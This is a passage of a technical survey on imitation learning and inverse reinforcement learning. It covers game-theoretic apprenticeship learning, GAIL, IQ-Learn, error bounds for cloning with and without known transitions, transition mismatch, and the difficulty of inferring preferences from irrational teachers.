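Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), object that matching feature expectations makes the learner almost as good as the teacher but also almost as bad. They treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, an opponent picks the weights, and the learner's score is its lead over the teacher:

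v = max over ψ, min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_T)

The opponent's weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so someone has to know whether each feature raises or lowers the reward and define the features so that more is always better.

The score v is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't matter, so we can assume the learner chooses after seeing the weights. It can then pick the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the teacher. The score can also be positive, as it is for the mediocre teacher in the three-state world if the second feature is −1 in the ditch. The teacher then has (4.5, −4.5) and "always forward" has (9, 0), so the learner leads by 4.5 on both features and wins by 4.5 whatever the weights are.

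To find a good mixture, the algorithm starts with equal feature weights and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shrinks each weight according to how well this policy did on that feature compared with the teacher, so the features on which the learner lags count for more in the next round. At the end, it mixes the policies from all rounds equally. The number of rounds grows only with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

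Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Teacher | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
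| | Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from a version that sets the teacher's feature expectations to zero and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. It drove as well as the learner with the bad teacher, so that learner's good driving came from the signs of the features rather than from the demonstrations. The learner was more dangerous with the fast teacher than with no teacher. If only speed mattered, a slower learner would do worse than this teacher, so the learner drove fast even though it collided every two seconds.

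If nobody knows the sign of a feature, the designer can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature lowers the score v to zero and returns the learner to mimicry, because the opponent can then penalize departures from the teacher in either direction.

### Adversarial imitation with a learned classifier

All these guarantees depend on hand-chosen features. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) consider rewards that can be any function of state and action. They prove that inferring such a reward by maximum causal entropy and then computing the best policy for it gives a policy with exactly the teacher's occupancy measure. The reward acts as a set of multipliers, one for each constraint that the learner must visit a state-action pair as often as the teacher does.

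Exact matching is useless with a limited number of recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in them, and the learner would have to avoid every such pair. A practical method has to penalize differences in occupancy more gently, and the choice of penalty determines the method. If the penalty compares only a few features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's method or Syed and Schapire's, apart from an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon instead measure the difference with a neural network that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the teacher's. The method, known as GAIL, solves

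min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_T[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ × entropy of π

D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner, E_T is an average over the teacher's pairs, and λ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Training alternates between three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate these pairs from the teacher's.
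3. Change the policy slightly so that it earns more of the reward −log D(s, a), and return to step 1.

For given policies, the best classifier is D = d_π/(d_π + d_T), where d_π and d_T are the occupancy measures of the learner and the teacher. Suppose the learner in the three-state world flips a coin before each run to decide whether to go forward or to the side throughout that run. It visits the teacher's pairs half as often as the teacher does, so for those pairs D is 1/3 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. Where the learner steps to the side, D is 1 and the reward is 0. The learner therefore shifts toward going forward. Once it matches the teacher, D is 1/2 and the reward is about 0.69 for every pair they visit. The final classifier no longer separates good actions from bad ones, so, as Osa and colleagues note, GAIL does not recover a reward function.

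Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with about 50 state-action pairs per recording. In the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70 percent of the teacher's performance, however many recordings it had. A humanoid trained with GAIL matched its teacher exactly, while cloning never got above 60 percent. The two older methods with fixed features did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". But cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on Reacher, a simple task with a simulated arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as the teachers had needed to learn from the true reward.

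### The cost of the inner loop

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. This inner loop takes little computation on a small grid, but without a fast planner the learner has to find each policy by trial and error. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind may need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions just to reach half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the horizon.

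For example, a lock might open only after one particular sequence of 20 moves, with two choices for each move. A learner that explores blindly may have to try most of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, while a policy cloned from a single recording of the teacher could open the lock at once. The inner loop has turned an easy imitation problem into a hard search problem. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even if the reward is high along the teacher's path and low everywhere else, a standard learner still has to visit the other paths to find out that they are bad.

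Swamy and colleagues start the learner in states from the teacher's recordings. One version works backward:

1. Put the learner in states that the teacher reached at the last step, and find the best policy for that step.
2. Move to states from one step earlier. Try different actions there, and let the policies already found finish the run.
3. Continue back to the first step.

In the lock example, this takes two trials per step, or 40 in total. In general, the number of interactions per step grows only with the cube of the horizon.

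The disadvantage is that errors can again grow with T², as in the worst case for behavioral cloning, because the learner practices from the teacher's states rather than its own. But unlike in behavioral cloning, the learner sees the consequences of its actions. Suppose a 100-step task has three rows, the teacher stays in the middle row, and only the bottom row is bad. The learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 10 percent of the time, and its later policies go straight. A cloned policy would go straight at the first step too, and lose about 10 steps of reward on average. A learner that tries out the whole run discovers that it should move up a row at the first step, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle.

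For practical use, Swamy and colleagues recommend a version called FILTER, which starts some practice runs from the teacher's states and the rest from the task's ordinary starting states. In four of five simulated environments, it found good policies with much less practice than a strong GAIL-like method. An even mix worked best for walking and running tasks, while starting only from the teacher's states worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

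A simulator can usually place the learner in any state, but this is difficult with a physical robot. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids the problem by adding the teacher's transitions to the stored experience the learner trains on. The learner can then learn that these states are valuable without first reaching them. The method also uses the teacher's recorded next action to estimate each state's value, because the learner's own choice there may still be poor.

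### Removing the loop

Another approach is to learn a single function that determines both the policy and the reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the soft Q-function for this. With σ = 1, any candidate Q gives a policy through the Boltzmann formula. It also gives a soft value V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) and a reward

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

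The learner therefore doesn't need to alternate between rewards and policies. It can search directly for the Q that maximizes

Σ d_T(s, a) f(r_Q(s, a)) − E[V(s₀)]

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. One common choice of f is f(x) = x − x²/(4α), which discourages large rewards, with α setting how strongly. The first term is then the teacher's return under the implied reward, minus a penalty. The second is the most that any policy could earn under that reward, including the entropy bonus. If every state-action pair has its own Q-value, the objective has only one peak, so there is no contest between two networks to destabilize training. For large problems, a neural network represents Q, and recorded transitions take the place of the transition probabilities.

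Given a single recording, IQ-Learn came close to the teacher in all five simulated locomotion tasks that Garg and colleagues report. On the humanoid, it scored 5,227, while the teacher scored 5,313 and GAIL scored 233. GAIL had matched its teacher on a humanoid task in Ho and Ermon's experiments, so its low score here may come from having only one recording or from differences in the setup.

The implied rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on a hopping task, but Garg and colleagues warn that the implied rewards depend on the environment's transitions. Swamy and colleagues object to recovering a reward through a Q-function for the same reason. If a bridge closes, the reward for driving along a road stays the same, but the value of every road that leads to the bridge changes. A Q-function encodes this information about the environment, which the learner then has to remove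 to get a reward.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, go further and train each component only once. Their method begins with a diffusion policy cloned from the recordings. Such a policy contains an estimate of how the log probability of an action changes as the action changes slightly. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher,

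σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and V(s) doesn't depend on the action. The slope of the left side with respect to the action is therefore also the slope of Q. The method then has three stages:

1. Fit a Q-function with these slopes, rank the teacher's actions slightly above nearby ones, and estimate V from Q.
2. Choose an offset b(s) for each state, because the slopes show which actions are better in a state but not how good the state is. The method picks offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give final states a value of zero.
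3. Compute the rewards from the corrected Q and V, and train a network to predict them.

The offset in the second stage changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping. Apart from the condition on final states, the teacher's behavior cannot determine the right offset, so the preference for small rewards is an assumption.

On six maze and manipulation tasks, training took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, including training for the diffusion policy. This was 41 to 69 percent less than the fastest alternative on each task. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Results got worse when Chen and colleagues used only half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the slopes are reliable only near recorded actions. The method returns a reward and not a policy, so to test it on the mazes and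 the kitchen tasks, they still had to train a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

### When an inferred reward beats cloning

An inferred reward helps most when demonstrations are scarce, practice is easy, and a simple reward explains the behavior. Assuming a simple reward rules out many policies before the learner sees any data. In the three-state world with features for goal and ditch, only four of the eight deterministic policies are best for some pair of weights, ignoring ties. For example, no pair of weights would lead a learner to go forward in start but step to the side in goal, because both states offer the same choice between goal and ditch.

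With enough clean recordings, this advantage can disappear. Swamy and colleagues gave their learners 25 recordings per task and note that simple cloning matches the teacher under those conditions on the walking and running tasks. To make these tasks harder, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. FILTER then did better than cloning on most of the tasks, because it had practiced under these disturbances and the recordings contained none. The test doesn't show how cloning would have done if the teacher had also been disturbed while recording, which would have added examples of recovery.

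A learner that cannot practice in the environment loses much of the benefit. Viano and colleagues prove that some methods based on value functions, including popular ones, can fail to match the teacher even with unlimited recordings if they have no further access to the environment or the teacher, because the learner may reach states that no recording covers. They also show that having a class of candidate rewards that contains the true one is not enough in general, even when the learner can query the teacher. A simple reward can lead to complicated long-run values, which the learner must represent or compute before it can act well.

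## What knowing the transitions adds

The methods described so far make very different assumptions about what the learner knows of its environment. Behavioral cloning needs no information about the transitions, GAIL needs somewhere to practice, and Ng and Russell's test needs every transition probability. Greater access makes more of the three goals achievable:

| Access | Copy the policy | Infer the reward | Get a good policy by way of a reward |
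|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Supervised learning | Only as far as the recordings show where rejected actions lead | Unreliable in states that no recording covers |
| Recordings plus extra experience without rewards | The same | Fit a transition model, or average over the recorded transitions | Plan in the fitted model and penalize unfamiliar states |
| A simulator or live environment | The same, plus replaying the teacher's actions | Sample runs and compare them with the teacher's | Reinforcement learning on each trial reward |
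| Exact transition probabilities | The same, plus planning a way back to familiar states | Compute the value of every action exactly | Dynamic programming on each trial reward |

With recordings alone, the learner sees the results only of actions the teacher took, so a noisy teacher is more informative than a perfect one. In the three-state world, a Boltzmann-rational teacher with σ = 1 mistakenly steps to the side on 15 percent of its visits to start, which lets the learner see where "side" leads. With σ = 0.25, this happens only about once in 900 visits. Extra experience fills this gap and is easy to collect, because it can come from a random policy or another robot's failed attempts. It shows where actions lead but not what the teacher wants.

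Access to the teacher is separate from knowledge of the transitions. Viano and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on queries that the classic inverse RL methods use known transitions or interaction with the environment, but no queries to the teacher.

### The value of known transitions in finite problems

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measures how much knowing the transitions helps. Each problem has S states and lasts H steps, and the learner gets N recordings of the teacher. Each step earns a reward of up to 1. The teacher is deterministic but may follow a different rule at each step.

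The error of behavioral cloning, the expected total reward it loses compared with the teacher, is then at most of order SH²/N. At any given step, the teacher has at most about an S/N chance of being in a state the recordings don't show at that step. By step t, the learner has met such a state with probability at most about St/N, and it may lose 1 unit of reward per step from then on. Adding up these losses over all steps gives the SH²/N bound. This agrees with the quadratic growth that Foster and colleagues found for policies with separate parameters at each step.

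If the learner doesn't know the transitions, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if the learner can query the teacher during N runs of its own. If the actions are also continuous, errors can grow exponentially, as Simchowitz and colleagues proved.

Known transitions don't reveal what the teacher would do in an unseen state, but they let the learner plan a way back to states it has seen. Rajaraman and colleagues' method, Mimic-MD, does this in four steps:

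1. Split the recordings at random into two halves.
2. Copy the teacher's action wherever the first half shows it. As long as a run stays in these states, the learner can simulate the teacher exactly.
3. Use the second half to estimate how often the teacher leaves these states, and which state-action pairs it visits at each later step.
4. Among all policies that copy the first half, choose the one whose visits after leaving are closest to these estimates.

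The gain comes from having less to estimate. Estimating from N recordings how a total probability m is divided among S states gives an error of about √(Sm/N). A method that matches all the teacher's visits, as GAIL tries to do, has m = 1 at every step, so its total error over H steps is H√(S/N). Mimic-MD estimates only what happens after a run has left the familiar states, so m is at most about St/N at step t. The error at that step is then S√t/N, which adds up to SH^(3/2)/N over all H steps.

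With 10 states and 100 steps, the three formulas give these errors, leaving out constants:

| Recordings | Behavioral cloning | Matching all visits | Mimic-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Matching works better than cloning when recordings are scarce, but worse when they are plentiful. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) explain the worse performance in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. Suppose the teacher's usual action sends a drone over open ground or through trees with equal probability, and 55 of 100 recordings happen to go through the trees. To reproduce the 55 percent, the learner may have to take an action that the teacher never took. Cloning avoids this mistake because it fits only the teacher's actions.

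The remedy needs a simulator but not the transition probabilities. The learner replays the teacher's recorded actions thousands of times, which brings the share of flights through the trees close to 50 percent, and then matches this improved estimate. Few states recur exactly in large problems, so the learner gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how well it knows the teacher's action there. It multiplies these weights along a run to set how much the replay counts, and relies on the original recordings for the remainder. Even with a weight of 0.99 in every state, the product falls to 0.37 after 100 steps, so long replays count for much less than short ones. This method significantly improved on ordinary matching in several simulated control tasks.

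### Why the errors cannot shrink further

The 2020 paper left open whether a better method could reach SH/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that the factor of H^(3/2) is unavoidable with three or more states. With two states, Mimic-MD's error is nearly linear in H. The paper also showed that Mimic-MD's optimization problem is solvable in polynomial time.

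The proof uses a fork that a run reaches with a probability of about 1/N at each step. One branch gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives none, and the teacher may choose differently at each step. A fixed share of these choices never appears in the recordings. Each unseen choice changes the expected reward at the last step by about 1/N, in a direction the learner can't determine. About H such unknowns partly cancel, so their sum is uncertain by √H/N rather than H/N. Summing this uncertainty over all the steps gives H^(3/2)/N.

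An optimal teacher would always take the branch that leads to the reward, so a single recorded choice would show which branch that is. When the teacher is optimal, Rajaraman and colleagues can reduce the error in this example to order H/N, up to logarithmic factors. For any problem with three states and a reward only at the last step, they reach 1/N, regardless of the horizon. If the transitions are unknown, assuming an optimal teacher doesn't improve the worst-case error.

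### Paying for the transitions with practice

A learner in a live environment has to discover the transitions by acting. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares the known rates. In finite problems, MB-TAIL comes within ε of the teacher's return with about SH^(3/2)/ε recordings, as few as Mimic-MD needs, but it also needs about H³S²A/ε² practice runs, where A is the number of actions. With 10 states, two actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, that is 10,000 recordings and 200 million practice runs, while cloning needs 100,000 recordings and no practice. These are upper bounds without constants or logarithms, but they suggest that replacing recordings with practice makes sense only where practice runs are very easy to collect.

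Li and colleagues' own method, MB-AIL, extends the idea to large problems. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy and records the transitions.
2. It updates the reward to favor the teacher's recordings over its own runs.
3. It keeps every transition model that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one.
4. It picks the policy and model from this set that promise the highest return, which encourages it to explore where the models disagree.

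The number of recordings MB-AIL needs depends on the number of candidate rewards, and the amount of practice depends on the candidate transition models. For cloning, the number of recordings depends on both, because the teacher's policy depends on both the reward and the transitions. With 100 candidate rewards and a million candidate transition models, there can be 10⁸ optimal policies. The bounds grow with the logarithms of these numbers, so MB-AIL needs about a quarter as many recordings as cloning. Practice can't replace the recordings completely. If the teacher's return has variance σ_E², some problems require on the order of σ_E²/ε² recordings however much the learner practices.

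### Inferring rewards with unknown transitions

To infer a reward, the learner has to estimate the value of actions the teacher rejected. Economists usually start from the log probability of the recordings, which has two parts:

Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward affects only the first sum, but the transitions affect both, because the teacher chooses actions according to where it expects them to lead. A two-step estimator first estimates the transitions from the second sum, which in a small problem means counting how often each action led to each state. It then holds the transitions fixed and finds the reward that best explains the teacher's choices. Hotz and Miller's method also estimates the teacher's choice probabilities in the first step.

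A joint estimator fits the reward and the transitions together. Suppose a teacher attempts a jump five times and lands it four times, a success rate of 80 percent by counting. If the teacher's other choices show that it values landing highly, yet it rarely jumps, a joint estimator will lower that figure. Joint estimation uses more of the evidence, and Rawat and Rust note that full maximum likelihood has the usual efficiency guarantees when the model is right. If the model of the teacher is wrong, however, the error also distorts the estimated transitions. The two-step method avoids this by estimating the transitions without assumptions about the teacher.

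Some estimators avoid needing a transition model by using each recorded next state in place of the average over all possible ones. Minimizing squared error can then bias the learned values. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the action is worth 4.5, but each recorded outcome is either 9 or 0, so the correct value is always off by 4.5. The learner could reduce this error by assigning the two states values that are closer together than their true values.

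Rawat and Rust describe two ways around this. Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimator requires the errors to average out when weighted by chosen features, rather than to be small, so good and bad luck cancel. GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state and subtracts the part of the squared error that comes from luck. Methods like Adusumilli and Eckardt's are less precise than maximum likelihood when a simple formula describes the transitions, but more robust when describing them takes a complicated formula.

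### Reweighting sampled runs

Maximum entropy inverse RL needs the average feature counts of runs under each trial reward. The learner can estimate them from runs of a different policy q by giving each run τ the weight

exp(θ·f(τ)) / Πₜ q(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ and f are again the reward weights and feature counts. The transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel.

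In the earlier example with two actions, a policy that chooses at random produces each of the four runs 25 percent of the time. At the fitted weight of log 3, the runs have relative weights of 9, 3, 1 and 1, or 64, 21, 7 and 7 percent of the total. This is the same distribution as before, calculated without a transition model. When transitions are random, though, this weighting reproduces the 2008 model, which favors gambles too strongly.

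The estimate is poor when q rarely produces runs that the trial reward favors, because the few it does produce then get nearly all the weight. Guided Cost Learning, another method in Rawat and Rust's survey, addresses this by improving q as it learns the reward. After each change to the reward, it trains the policy for only a few iterations and uses the new runs for the next estimate.

### Offline inverse RL with a learned model

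If the learner can't collect new runs, it can fit a transition model to all the experience it has and practice inside the model. In offline inverse RL, the learner alternates between finding a good policy in the model and changing the reward so that the teacher's runs score higher than that policy's. The danger is that planning favors policies that score well only because the model is wrong.

Suppose each forward step in the three-state world carries an effort penalty of 0.2, so going forward in goal earns 0.8. The recordings contain no sidesteps, and the model wrongly predicts that a sidestep from goal stays in goal. Sidestepping forever then appears to earn 10, compared with 8 for going forward, but a sidestep from goal actually leads straight to the ditch.

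A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, such as where several models trained on the same data make different predictions. With a penalty of 0.5 per unfamiliar step, the imagined plan earns only 5, so the learner goes forward.

The penalty can also distort the inferred reward. The teacher's own actions are always familiar, so if every other action carries a penalty, copying the teacher is optimal even when the reward is zero everywhere. Experience from other policies helps because it makes some of the actions the teacher rejected familiar too. Without such experience, an offline learner with a strong penalty does little more than behavioral cloning.

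### How a wrong transition model distorts the reward

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose transitions differ from the teacher's. In its example, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, which give rewards of 1 and −1 per step, respectively, forever. The first action fails with probability ε in the teacher's world, leading to the bad state instead, but never fails in the learner's.

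The teacher always tries for the good state, but with ε = 0.1 it ends up in the bad state by chance 10 percent of the time. A learner that matches the teacher's visits has to go there deliberately equally often. With a discount of 0.9, this lowers the learner's return from 9 to 7.2.

The inferred reward is wrong as well. Maximum causal entropy with σ = 1 explains the visits by a reward difference of

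(1 − γ)/γ × log((1 − ε)/ε)

between the good state and the bad one. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.24, although the true difference is 2. At ε = 0.6 it is −0.05, so the learner concludes that the teacher prefers the bad state. The teacher still had every reason to try for the good one, since the other action would have failed every time.

For rewards of size at most R_max, Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

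γR_max d/(1 − γ)²

Here d is the largest difference between the two worlds' transition probabilities for any state and action, summed over next states. In the example d is 2ε, or 0.2, and the bound is 18, the whole range of possible returns, while the actual loss is 1.8. A learned simulator would have to be very accurate for the bound to guarantee a small loss, since moving just half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another allows a loss of up to 0.9.

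Sometimes the learner can't match the teacher. For example, if the learner's world had failures and the teacher's didn't, no policy could reach the good state as often as the teacher did. The inferred reward for that state would grow without limit, although the resulting policy would still be correct.

Viano and colleagues protect the learner by training it against an opponent that takes over a fixed share of its actions and chooses the worst one available. If the opponent controls 10 percent of the actions in the example, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state, and the learner can always choose the good one. In grid worlds with random slips, the ordinary method got worse as the teacher's world became noisier, while this version stayed closer to the best possible return. It did slightly worse than the ordinary method when the two worlds were nearly alike. Someone also has to choose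 the opponent's share in advance, and if it is too small, performance again falls as the mismatch grows.

### What the teacher believes

The teacher chooses actions based on what it believes the transitions are. Most methods assume that these beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. But people often have false beliefs about how a vehicle or an unfamiliar device will respond, and a learner that ignores this will mistake a false belief for a strange preference.

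Consider a Boltzmann-rational teacher with σ = 1 that believes "forward" from start reaches goal with probability b and otherwise ends in the ditch, where "side" always leads. If both actions earn the same immediate reward, the log-odds of going forward are

γ × b × (V(goal) − V(ditch))

With a discount of 0.9, a belief of 1 and a value difference of 1.9 multiply to 1.71, as do a belief of 0.5 and a difference of 3.8. The learner therefore can't tell a confident teacher with mild preferences from a doubtful one with strong preferences. More generally, with three states and two actions, the learner has to infer 12 transition probabilities and six rewards from a policy with only three free numbers.

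Progress therefore requires assuming either the reward or the teacher's beliefs about the transitions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, is about inferring those beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances of winning.

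If the learner does recover the teacher's beliefs, it should use them only to infer the reward. It should then plan its own actions using that reward and the real transitions. A learner that also planned with the teacher's beliefs would repeat the teacher's mistakes.

### Acting where the transitions have changed

Even a correct model of the teacher's environment may not describe the environment where the learner has to act. An inferred reward can transfer to new transitions, but only if it captures what the teacher wants and the learner can plan in the new environment. A learner without such knowledge can fall back on the stopping rule of Goel and colleagues, an approach they call selective imitation. The learner compares its own policy with other policies, which they call "validators".

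A learner that can stop must rarely do so in the original environment, since one that always stops is useless. In a new environment, it must do nearly as well as the teacher until it stops.

The learner doesn't know which of the policies that fit its data is the teacher's, so the validators have to work for all of them. A small number is enough. If the teacher's policy and K validators are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the learner in any run, so the teacher's policy is the sole first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, the learner would continue past its first disagreement with the teacher in at most 1 percent of runs. A game-theoretic argument extends this to whichever policy the teacher follows, provided the learner picks its validators at random from a suitable distribution.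 The learner finds that distribution using state-only recordings of the teacher in the new environment.

The number of validators doesn't depend on the horizon H or on how many policies fit the data. Applying an earlier stopping method separately at each step would require a number of recordings that grows with H². For deterministic policies with a bounded total cost, the method of Goel and colleagues needs only about log|Π|/ε² recordings of each kind to keep both the stopping rate and the loss below ε. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many recordings, whereas ordinary cloning in an unchanged environment takes twice as many. If the teacher's policy is stochastic, a single disagreement is weak evidence, so the learner adds up the differences between policies over the run and stops when the total exceeds a limit. Learning from such a teacher can require on the order of 1/ε³ labeled recordings,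 even in single-step tasks.

In the earlier gust example, this learner stops in the ditch even if the new recordings show the teacher moving from there back to start. A learner that knew the transitions could infer that the teacher went forward, and do the same to climb out.

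## When the teacher is not optimal

So far we have assumed that the teacher either chooses perfectly or makes random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly putting off unpleasant work or underestimating how long a job will take.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of a teacher that procrastinates. It can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. Once it has a membership, it can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home. The teacher uses hyperbolic discounting, so a reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + t) as much as an immediate one. Before the purchase, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the teacher buys. Once it is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. If it never foresees this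 change of mind, it will buy a membership and go home without exercising every time.

A learner that clones this policy also buys memberships and never uses them. Apprenticeship learning can produce the same behavior, because it matches the teacher's feature expectations, which reflect the unused memberships.

Inverse RL can do worse by treating the teacher's mistake as a goal. When a teacher buys a gym membership but always goes home afterward, a learner that assumes an optimal teacher with ordinary discounting must infer that buying has a reward of at least 0 in itself. It concludes that the teacher doesn't mind paying or even enjoys it. Such a learner might then buy a membership at every gym in town.

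Allowing for random noise doesn't solve this. With a discount of 0.9, exercising is worth 11 more than going home, so a Boltzmann-rational teacher with σ = 1 would go home about once in 60,000 visits. A learner that sees the teacher go home every time will infer that exercise isn't worth the effort.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone is not enough to infer a teacher's mistakes along with its reward. The paper describes a teacher by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the teacher's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

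Every reward belongs to some pair that explains the policy, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs, shown here with what each would imply about the gym teacher:

| Planner | Reward | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces π | 0 everywhere | The teacher wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action π takes, 0 for the others | The teacher wants to pay and go home |
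| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action π takes, 0 for the others | The teacher wants to do anything else and always fails |

Negating both the planner and the reward in any explanation of a policy gives another explanation of the same policy. Suppose a planner p applied to a reward R gives the policy π, and let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R also gives π, so a skilled teacher that wants R behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse teacher that wants −R.

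Seeing more environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward when the learner has a correct model of the teacher's behavior, but it may not when the planner is unknown, because the planner can differ between environments. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the learner already knows what the teacher would do in every state, so further observation adds no information.

Whatever policy the learner follows, there is a reward the learner cannot rule out under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the largest possible. This is because a policy's shortfalls under any reward and its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

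### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that explains the policy is therefore, with a line or two added, a program for the policy itself. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
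2. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy's program and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more, such as how strong each bias is in each situation. The policy doesn't settle these questions, so the program is longer.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, between people, and even in one person from one moment to the next. But the upside-down pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Negating both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so a learner that had found the right explanation couldn't use simplicity to prefer it to its exact opposite.

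One reply is to measure simplicity differently. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the reflex explanation, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new degenerate pair could use the reflex explanation in some states and the greedy explanation in others. Measuring length in a programming language that makes the right pair very short would work, but choosing that language requires already knowing which pair is right.

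Examining the teacher's internal decision procedure is more promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with a hand that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either explains the call. Alice's decision procedure would show which reward she has, since she calculates odds from the cards in the first case and reads Bob's behavior in the second. But an observer would still have to know what the variables in that procedure stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

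The learner could also ask Alice about her motives. But her answer is more behavior to interpret, and the learner has to assume that she is honest about her motives and knows what they are.

People do judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. In the gym example, it helps a lot to assume that nobody enjoys paying a fee for its own sake. The purchase then makes sense only as a step toward exercising, and going home looks like a failure to follow through. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of inference. It applies to a learner that has only behavior and a preference for simplicity, and few proposals limit the learner to those two things.

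### How wrong a behavioral model can be

If the learner has to assume something about the teacher, it matters how far the teacher may depart from the assumption. In their 2024 analysis of the standard behavioral models, Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for a learner that knows the teacher's policy:

| The learner assumes a teacher that is | The inferred reward has the right best policies if the teacher instead | The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if the teacher instead |
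|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | (no departure is safe) | (no departure is safe) |
| Boltzmann-rational, with the ordinary Q-function | Takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Has a different noise level σ |
| Boltzmann-rational, with the soft Q-function | Meets a condition with no simple description | Has a different noise level σ |

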